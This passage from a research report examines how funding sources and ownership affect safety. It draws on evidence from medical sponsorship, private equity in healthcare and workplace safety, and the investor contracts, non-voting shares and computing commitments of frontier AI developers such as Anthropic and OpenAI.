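Sponsorship would do less damage if readers knew who had paid for a study and discounted its results accordingly. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether 269 internists, doctors who specialise in treating adults, did this. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a New England Journal of Medicine blog post, describes the design. The doctors read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly gave each trial strong, middling or weak methods, and each summary carried one of three kinds of funding disclosure.

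The doctors trusted trials with stronger methods more. They also rated trials as less rigorous, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when a pharmaceutical company had paid for the research. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to an NEJM summary for clinicians. Because the researchers assigned methods and funder separately, the doctors must have marked down some well-designed industry trials only because of their sponsor. That may be a mistake in a single case, but it is a defensible habit if, as Cochrane's reviewers found, the bias does not show up in the methods.

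Readers in later experiments did not show the same caution. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a randomised trial in which statements about funding or conflicts of interest had no large effect on general practitioners' confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic, and disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found it. Psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or took industry money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. Disclosure therefore lets readers discount a result, but many don't, and those with industry ties may be the least likely to.

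### Industry money in AI and social media research

Studies of AI research mostly count funding and industry ties and do not compare the findings of funded and unfunded work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched for company funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers.

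These figures understate industry's role because a company's own staff may have no outside funder to acknowledge in their papers, and companies increasingly publish on their own websites. Gnewuch and Ruas also describe an earlier study that counted authors' ties instead of acknowledgements. In that study, 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

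Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another somewhat more, and older work less. Industry might have funded the best research or made the research it funded better known, and citation counts can't show which. The data end in 2022, before most of the current spending on AI.

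Social media research gives a more detailed view, partly because researchers in the field often study companies that also build AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, during the period each journal's disclosure rules cover, had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their staff.

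They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie. The definition is broad, since a joint paper with a Microsoft researcher counts even if the article is about Twitter. But when the team checked journal editors' CVs, it found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so the true share of articles with ties is probably higher than 49%.

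A small share of researchers held most of these ties. Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had any, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Editors had ties more often than authors, at 34%, and none of the published articles disclosed them. Including an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team calculated that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. The 80% figure depends on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and they may not be typical.

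Ties to industry also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to place responsibility on users. They were scarce in research on how platforms work, where harm from a company's design would be easiest to find. Three other topics, including mental health, showed no clear imbalance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who already had those interests.

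### Applying the findings to a developer's own safety work

The sponsor in most of these studies is the company that sells the product, which in frontier AI is the developer rather than its investors. The medical evidence therefore gives us a reason to expect developers' reports on their own models to favour the developer, whoever owns the shares. Google DeepMind, for example, has no outside venture backers, but Alphabet still has products to sell. The evidence does not show that a developer with cautious investors would report more honestly than one with impatient investors.

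An academic who takes company money still has another employer, can apply for public grants and submits work to a journal the company does not own. A developer's safety researchers lack these protections in their main job. The company pays them, often partly in shares, and owns the models, computers and test results. Technology companies generally bind their scientists to confidentiality and require approval before they publish, according to a 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They also cite Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who had refused to withdraw a paper on problems with large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation.

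The laboratory Philip Morris bought in Germany in 1970 is a closer parallel than the university laboratory. According to Bero, its coordinator sent findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. They withheld evidence that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the laboratory published a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. Outsiders learned how the system worked because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of documents.

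A company can also avoid inconvenient findings by not doing the research, and comparing published studies would not reveal this. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm. Meta said any deletions protected children's privacy.

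A developer that tests and publishes still chooses the tests and decides what counts as a worrying result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the danger with two standards used in research involving Meta. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Studies of Facebook's effect on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of tests. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of a result that large arising by chance was 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after, and the researchers judged the effect not significant, although it would have met the standard in the well-being study. The stricter rule is better statistics, and the problem is using a looser one for good news.

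Developers can make similar choices when they apply a frontier safety framework. Whether a model reaches a danger threshold may depend on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities, which tasks they include and how much uncertainty they tolerate. A developer that makes these choices after seeing the scores could stay below its own threshold without falsifying anything. If it makes and publishes them in advance, outsiders can at least check whether it later changed them.

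Developers have some incentive to be accurate, because engineers need to know what a model can do before they build on it. The statin studies fit this pattern, because the industry's animal data were no more favourable to the drugs than other researchers' data, but its conclusions were more favourable. Readers of a system card might therefore learn more from the individual test results than from the developer's overall judgement that a model is safe enough to release.

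The comparison with universities is weakest on research priorities. Myers estimated what it takes to persuade independent scientists to change topic, but a developer can reassign its staff or give their computing time to another team. Researchers can resign in protest, which harms a company that struggles to replace them, but they cannot take the models with them. OpenAI dissolved its safety team in 2024, which shows how quickly a programme can end inside a company, whatever the cause.

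## Studies of owners and safety in other industries

Regulators outside AI have counted injuries and deaths for decades, and many of the companies they oversee have changed owners or run short of cash. Researchers can therefore compare safety at the same nursing home, hospital or factory before and after its ownership or finances change.

Much of this work concerns private equity firms, which raise money from pension funds and other investors, buy whole companies with a lot of borrowed money, and usually try to sell them within a few years. Such an owner has complete formal control, which no outside investor has at Anthropic or OpenAI. Other studies look at companies that kept their owners but came under financial pressure, a situation closer to funding dependence.

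### Comparing the same firm before and after

Researchers measure how much safety changed at hospitals that private equity firms bought and subtract the change at similar hospitals that kept their owners. Simply comparing private equity hospitals with other hospitals would mislead, because the firms choose which hospitals to buy, and those hospitals may already have been more or less safe than the others.

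*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) applied this method to 51 US hospitals that private equity firms bought and 259 that they did not. Infections after certain operations rose from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 patients at the purchased hospitals and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others. The difference between these changes is 15.7 infections per 10,000 patients, or 16.0 after adjusting for differences between the patients. This result is only suggestive because few patients had these operations, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.3 fewer infections to 34.2 more.

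The method assumes that the purchased hospitals and the comparison hospitals would have changed in the same way if there had been no purchases. Researchers check this by comparing the two groups' trends before the purchases, but they cannot rule out that buyers picked hospitals that were about to get worse for some other reason.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

The largest effect on deaths comes from US nursing homes. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them between 2000 and 2017. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 4.2 million short-stay patients at these and other for-profit homes, all with Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, from a base of about 18%.

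The purchased homes had also started to admit healthier patients, which could hide a fall in quality. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used distance to predict which home each patient would enter. People usually choose a home near where they live, and whether a private equity firm owns the nearest one has little to do with how ill they are. They found that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%, and estimate that this caused about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

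The second estimate is more than six times the first, and its reliability depends largely on whether the distance patients lived from a private equity home was effectively random. Patients who lived near these homes closely resembled the others in age and illness, and the effect did not appear before the purchases. The estimate is still imprecise, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Patients who went to a private equity home despite seeming most reluctant to use one did no worse there, and possibly a little better.

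After a purchase, nursing assistants and other frontline carers spent about 3% less time with each patient. Interest payments more than tripled, and rent rose by about 77% because owners often sold the buildings and the homes then had to lease them back. Spending shifted from care to costs that help the owner make a return. But by earlier estimates of how staffing affects deaths, the cut in carers' time would explain only about an eighth of the 2-point rise in the death rate.

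In the hospital study, complications that patients acquired during their stay rose by 25.4%. Falls rose by 27%, and bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes doctors place in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals placed fewer of these lines. Deaths in hospital decreased slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The decrease may have occurred because the purchased hospitals were treating slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere.

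A 2025 study by some of the same researchers did find more deaths. It compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 others, according to HealthDay's *Drop in hospital salaries, staffing reported after private equity acquisitions* (2025). Deaths in emergency departments rose by 13% after the purchased hospitals cut spending on emergency and intensive-care staff by 16–18%, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *New analyses highlight gaps and emerging risks of health care consolidation*. Intensive-care deaths did not change significantly, although those units were sending more patients elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

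The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to how many people were harmed. The 25.4% rise in complications was 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 hospital stays, which implies that the rate rose from about 18 to about 23 per 10,000. That is roughly one extra complication for every 2,200 Medicare stays. The other two results can be converted the same way.

| Outcome | Headline rise | Rate without private equity | Rate with private equity | Patients per extra case |
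|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications acquired in hospital | 25.4% | 18 per 10,000 | 23 per 10,000 | about 2,200 |
| Deaths in emergency departments | 13% | 54 per 10,000 | 61 per 10,000 | about 1,400 |
| Deaths during or soon after a nursing home stay | 11% | 1,800 per 10,000 | 1,995 per 10,000 | about 50 |

The smallest percentage corresponds to by far the greatest harm, because death is common among nursing home patients and even a small increase can mean many deaths. For rare accidents, a large percentage increase may amount to very few cases.

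Private equity does not always make care worse. The most recent of these studies, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026), found that after private equity firms bought primary care practices, hospital admissions did not change meaningfully and emergency visits fell modestly. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which private equity raised nurse staffing in more competitive nursing home markets and cut it in less competitive ones.

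### Firms under financial pressure

Stock-market investors can affect safety without buying the company. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared US companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group often push hard to reach the forecast, because a small miss can sharply lower the share price. Their injury rates were about 12% higher, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were higher where staff worked harder and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. Because the study compares different companies, bad management might explain both the struggle to meet forecasts and the higher injury rates.

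Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to establishing causation. They found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average. They then studied three outside events that changed companies' cash: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the price of oil. Each event affected an almost entirely different set of companies, so the three serve as separate tests. Together, the results suggest that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The effect was strongest at companies with more debt.

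Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and serious accidents are rare, which makes the benefit hard to prove to investors. They mention the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, and traced that decision to pressure to cut costs.

Lenders, who want their money back and do not pay for injuries, can cause the same damage when they take a more active role. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workers' safety deteriorates after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors the power to intervene.

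Plenty of cash does not guarantee safety either. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that when world metal prices jumped, US metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules. When mines received more cash without a reason to dig faster, injuries fell. In the earlier inequality, a price boom raises R, the revenue lost through delay, while spare cash lowers Δp, and in these mines the effect of the boom was usually larger.

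Ownership by a listed company had a similar effect in US coal mining. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found that safety got worse when listed companies owned mines, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was also concentrated where shareholders probably had difficulty monitoring managers, and where the previous private owner had strong ties to the local community.

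### Owners who made workplaces safer

If stock-market pressure harms workers, taking a company private might help them. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) linked government injury records to 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought. After the buyouts, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers (11% to 15%) compared with similar workplaces. The decline began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors also found fewer violations on unannounced visits, so the decline was probably not just underreporting.

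Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and where short-term investors had held many of the shares. In a 2018 draft of the study, injuries did not fall when the acquired company was already private. Executives told the researchers that new owners collected more data and monitored operations more closely, and that some set out to reduce injuries. Cohn and colleagues think freedom from quarterly targets may also have helped, but they call this explanation speculative.

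The private equity owners also gained from safer workplaces. The more a company's injury rate fell, the more likely its owner was to list it on the stock market, usually the most profitable way to sell. Good management might explain both the lower injury rates and the listings. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners who want a quick return always cut safety.

Large shareholders without full control can also push companies to behave better, or at least to earn better environmental and social scores. In *Do institutional investors drive corporate social responsibility?*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019) found that companies across 41 countries scored higher when institutions such as pension funds owned more of their shares. Further tests suggest that the investors caused the difference. Investors pushed harder after events that showed such measures could be profitable.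 A higher score is weaker evidence of better behavior than a lower injury rate, because a company can raise its score by publishing a policy without reducing harm.

### What investors change at young technology companies

Frontier AI developers have more in common with venture-backed technology companies than with nursing homes, but researchers studying venture-backed companies have mostly measured inventions, not accidents. In theory, going public could help or harm a company's research. Bernstein (2012) notes in *IPOs and Innovation* that it brings in more capital, but also exposes the company to market pressure and makes it easier for employees to leave.

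*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared technology companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Some withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell while they were selling their shares, which had nothing to do with the quality of their research. After a company listed, the quality of its own patents declined, skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The company then hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside. The abstract of an early draft, in Marginal Revolution's *Does going public affect innovation?* (2011), gives a 50% fall in the novelty of patents, but the published abstract has no figure.

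*Going Public* (2015), a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, similarly reports that listed companies introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs. If AI safety researchers behave like Bernstein's inventors, some will leave a newly listed developer once they can sell their shares. The developer could replace them, but the new hires might not share the founders' reasons for making its safety commitments. Anthropic's listing is too recent for anyone to test this.

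Investors can also change a private company just by visiting more often. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied new airline routes that shortened the journey between venture capitalists and their startups. The sample covered nearly 23,000 startups over 30 years, according to MIT News. After a direct flight opened, startups innovated more and were more likely to reach a successful sale or listing. Almost 90% of venture capitalists surveyed agreed that direct flights increased their contact with companies.

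The startup's contract presumably did not change when an airline opened a route, so the effect must have come mostly from the investor's attention and advice. This is the clearest measurement here of influence without new formal powers. It does not cover safety, though, and how much an attentive investor's expertise helps depends on the investor's aims. In Gupta and colleagues' study of nursing homes, the falls in ratings and staffing came from funds that specialised in healthcare and presumably knew best where to cut.

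### Which conditions hold at AI developers

Full control by owners led to more deaths in nursing homes but fewer injuries in factories, so control alone does not determine whether safety improves or worsens. The circumstances in which owners operate explain more of the difference.

Debt is the most consistent warning sign. Nursing homes with larger liabilities before a purchase had larger declines in staffing and ratings afterwards, and injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt. AI developers' fixed computing contracts work much like the nursing homes' new rent. But American nursing homes typically earn margins of 1% or 2%, while Anthropic has a large cash reserve. A sharp fall in revenue would make Anthropic's position much more like theirs, and OpenAI is already more exposed than Anthropic.

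Payment by volume is common in AI, as it is in nursing homes. Medicare pays a nursing home in full for the first 20 days of a stay, and private equity homes kept many short-stay patients longer. AI developers charge business customers largely by usage, so a model still in testing earns nothing. Demand for AI is also booming, and the mining study suggests that a boom can make companies careless even when they have money.

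Owners also seem more willing to cut safety measures that outsiders can't easily see. Private equity nursing homes cut the hours of assistants but raised those of registered nurses, possibly because regulators check that a home has enough registered nurses before it can collect Medicare payments. Cohn and colleagues mention a study that found restaurants' health inspection ratings improved after buyouts. An AI company's customers quickly notice wrong answers and slow service, but few outsiders can tell whether testers spent two weeks or two months looking for dangerous abilities. We should therefore expect financial pressure to affect the depth of testing before it affects whether a company publishes a safety report.

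Making companies pay for harm weakens the pressure to sacrifice safety for profit. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, in industries with strong unions, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. AI developers face no comparable rule for most harms, and the law on who pays when a model causes damage is unsettled. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the government used its buying power against safety limits.

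Owners' incentives also depend on whether the people at risk can reduce the company's profits in other ways. Workers in a dangerous factory can ask for higher wages or leave. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate, which gives owners a reason to care about safety. Nursing home patients have much less power, because public programmes supply three-quarters of the average home's revenue and patients hardly respond to published ratings. A business that buys an AI model is more like the factory worker, since it can switch suppliers, but outsiders harmed by the model have even less power than the patients.

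### Harms that these methods cannot count

The hospital researchers could detect 4.6 extra complications per 10,000 stays because they had records of 4.8 million stays, about 10,000 of them with a complication. A catastrophe at an AI developer would be far rarer. As an invented example, suppose that a certain kind of funding raised a developer's chance of a major accident from 1% to 1.25% a year, about the same proportional increase as in the hospitals. Over ten years, ten developers with that funding would have 1.25 accidents between them on average, and ten without it would have one. Nobody could distinguish that difference from luck, and there are fewer than twenty frontier developers to compare.

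Delay makes the problem worse. Gupta and colleagues could link a death to a nursing home because it happened within months of a stay. A model that someone copies or misuses may cause harm years after the decision to release it, when the company may have different owners and policies. Injury records also cover only the company's own workers. An oil refinery could prevent nearly all falls and burns and still be at risk of an explosion that kills its neighbours.

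Researchers could instead track the effort that goes into safety, such as the number of testers, their share of the computing power and how long they have before a release. These quantities change often enough to measure. But in the nursing home study, the fall in carers' time predicted only a small part of the rise in deaths, which is a reason not to rely on such measures too heavily. A developer could cut its safety staff slightly and become much more dangerous, or keep every tester while managers stopped listening to them.

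## What rights investors in AI developers hold

Investors in AI developers usually hold minority stakes, so they can't direct managers' spending as a full owner could, and their power depends largely on their contracts. Companies keep most of these contracts private, but a US government study, British competition reviews and Anthropic's stock-market filing have made parts of them public.

### The ordinary venture contract

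*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, a 2003 study of 213 venture deals by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, found that founders and investors bargain separately over claims on cash, votes, board seats and what happens if the company fails, so an investor's percentage stake is a poor guide to its power. Investors held a majority of the board in about a quarter of the deals. In most of the others, neither side had a majority, so outside directors held the deciding votes.

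An investor's economic rights are its claims on profits or sale proceeds, and they usually include getting its money back before the founders receive anything. Its control rights are its votes, board seats and vetoes. Most contracts also give it information rights, which let it see accounts and plans that outsiders cannot.

Standard investor vetoes cover a sale of the company, a change to its charter, or new shares that would rank ahead of the investor's own. They seldom cover product releases or safety tests, which founders treat as everyday business. But an investor that can block the next share issue may use that power to seek concessions on matters its contract does not cover.

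### What the cloud companies negotiated

The best evidence on AI contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. FTC staff described the replies in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

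The companies supplied evidence only up to September 2024. To protect the companies' secrets, staff redacted many details and often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without saying which partnership. Readers therefore cannot always tell whether a clause bound OpenAI or Anthropic.

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but dissented from its fifth part, in which staff speculated about effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick look at three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that part or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The objection does not apply to the fourth part, which describes the contracts.

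Investors' formal control rights were modest. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff noted that the companies used these rights to differing degrees.

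A clause about releases is more relevant to safety. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. The developer might want to offer a risky model only through its own service for a month, where its staff could watch for misuse. Under a strict reading of the clause, it would have to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time or delay the release. It could still withhold the model from everyone.

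The information rights were much broader. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data. Partners also had access to model specifications and development methods. In at least one partnership, each company placed engineers inside the other, and one respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. A cloud company with this access might learn of a delayed release, and perhaps the reason for it, long before the public does.

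Much of the money also returned to the investor as cloud spending. By public accounts, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon's first $4 billion came with a commitment from Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. At least one cloud company had said publicly that a separate team decided on the investment, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investments and cloud commitments as linked. One company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Another reasoned that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

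This arrangement makes an investor less afraid of losing its stake. Weiss's imagined investor would lose everything by closing the company, so its threat to do so might be a bluff. A cloud company that can resell the machines would lose less, which makes its threat more believable. But it would also lose a large customer, and by 2026 Amazon and Google had far more to lose than in 2024.

### When a minority stake counts as influence

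British merger law has a test well suited to investments in AI developers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, even without a majority of votes. A modest stake may be enough if it comes with board seats or if the smaller company depends heavily on the larger one.

The CMA applied the test to the same partnerships and reached different answers. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's deal with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the companies' combined share of supply was too low, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence. Two months later it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained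 actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

The Microsoft decision is the clearest official finding that an investor without control of the board can influence a frontier developer. But it concerns overall commercial policy, and the CMA did not investigate whether Microsoft had changed any safety decision. The Google decision came before Google pledged another $40 billion to Anthropic and before Anthropic's computing contracts grew to their current size.

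### Microsoft and OpenAI after October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. Under the older terms, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. The new agreement required an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

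Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the panel's verdict, whichever came first. The companies said this covered models that OpenAI meant to use only internally, but not their code or weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). An investor could therefore know about a system that OpenAI had decided not to release.

In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to choose its suppliers, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon also bought a stake in OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI had two rival cloud businesses as shareholders.

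Some investor rights can support safety. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, whichever company wanted to release it. This gave Microsoft a say in blocking dangerous launches, though it also had a financial interest in profitable ones.

OpenAI has also tried to place conditions on its investors. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the company had asked backers in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. In a sworn statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman denied a general ban but said that investors with access to confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors. This penalty suggests that investors valued their information rights.

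A ban like the one Reuters described would also affect safety indirectly. If the largest funds could back only one developer, a cautious newcomer would have fewer potential investors, and those funds would no longer hold stakes in several developers, which might otherwise lead them to care about the whole industry.

### Money that arrives on conditions

Several of the largest investments in 2026 included milestone tranches, which the investor pays only if the company meets a target. Nolan reports that in April Google promised Anthropic $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more tied to milestones. Amazon added $5 billion to the $8 billion it had already invested and committed up to $20 billion more. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes part of this total of up to $33 billion as dependent on milestones. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic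 S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it had paid another $5 billion by then.

| Investment announced in 2026 | Paid at the start | Still conditional at the announcement | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | $10 billion | up to $30 billion | Milestones, which may include revenue targets |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $5 billion | up to $20 billion | Milestones for at least part |
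| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | A stock-market listing or a technological milestone |

None of the known conditions concerns safety, although an investor could make a tranche depend on completing outside safety tests. A revenue target rewards an early release, a listing target rewards whatever makes a company attractive to public shareholders, and a technological target rewards greater capability.

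How much pressure a tranche creates depends on how easily the developer could replace it. Anthropic would have to give Google shares in return for the $30 billion, so the value at risk is only the extra cost of finding the money elsewhere or the loss from going without it. In the earlier invented example, the managers value two more months of testing at $900 million and would lose $400 million in sales, so they would accept an expected funding loss of up to $500 million to keep their promise. If the delay makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to miss a $30 billion tranche, and other investors would supply the money at an extra cost of $600 million, the expected loss is $120 million and the managers keep their promise. If nobody else would supply it, and losing the money would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion and they break it.

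Contracts can also limit how much a funder may own. Google's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 15%, according to Nolan. Rijo reports a 12% limit on Amazon's stake. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% after the listing, so the 12% limit must either exclude some of Amazon's shares or allow exceptions.

A cap on an investor's ownership does not necessarily limit how much funding it can provide. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, as part of a $26 billion private sale. If the purchase took Google past its ownership limit, a note, which is a form of debt, would cover the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that the purchase would also reduce a separate financing facility, so it partly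 changed the form of Google's support. A lender has no votes either, but it can still gain influence over the borrower, as the research on creditors and workplace safety found.

### Anthropic's non-voting shares

Amazon and Google own Class N shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes holders of these shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them. This exception is narrow. Under Delaware company law, for example, non-voting shareholders can vote on a charter change that would harm the rights of their own class.

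A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore cannot gain votes by keeping its shares, but an unaffiliated buyer would generally get votes with them. Those votes would have little effect, because one special share gives Anthropic's founders a majority of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board.

Without votes, these investors have almost no formal control over Anthropic. The cloud companies can still influence it by offering a better price for computing, promoting a model to their customers or slowing a delivery of chips.

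Non-voting shares may also limit shareholders' ability to promote safety. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders who care about harm can vote for the less harmful option. Amazon and Google could not do this at Anthropic because their shares are non-voting, and public shareholders could not outvote the founders.

### Cash and computing bills

Few developers of Anthropic's age have had as much cash. It had $131 billion before the listing, in which it sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Some existing shareholders sold the rest, so Anthropic received less than the headline $81.3 billion. With the full $26 billion private sale, it would have about $236 billion.

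Its computing commitments are several times larger, but published totals range from $276 billion to $895 billion. The totals differ mainly because reporters counted different contracts at different dates. Some cover only purchase commitments, which are promises to buy cloud services, or only leases, which are promises to rent chips or buildings.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) added up the minimum payments to three suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted cloud purchases, then added chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted leases Anthropic had signed by the end of June that had not yet begun. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) used the amended filing of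 2 November, which gave a combined total for the first time.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 but not yet started |
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | Minimum purchases from those three companies and SpaceX |
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future computing and infrastructure leases |
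| $475 billion | Kahn | Minimum cloud purchases from all major partners |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases signed by 30 September or afterwards |

The $475 billion of cloud purchases and the $417 billion of leases add up to $892 billion, close to the amended total. The total also keeps changing, with Anthropic's commitment to Google alone rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

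The largest figure is the best guide to Anthropic's long-term obligations, but the full amount is not due now. Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver the capacity, as Sean points out, and Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the power agreements last 20 years. Its customers, however, have made no comparable promise. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave at little notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract, compared with at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases, according to Kahn.

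Anthropic could keep the freedom to shrink by renting computing at short notice instead of making long commitments, but that costs more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on such rentals, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million.

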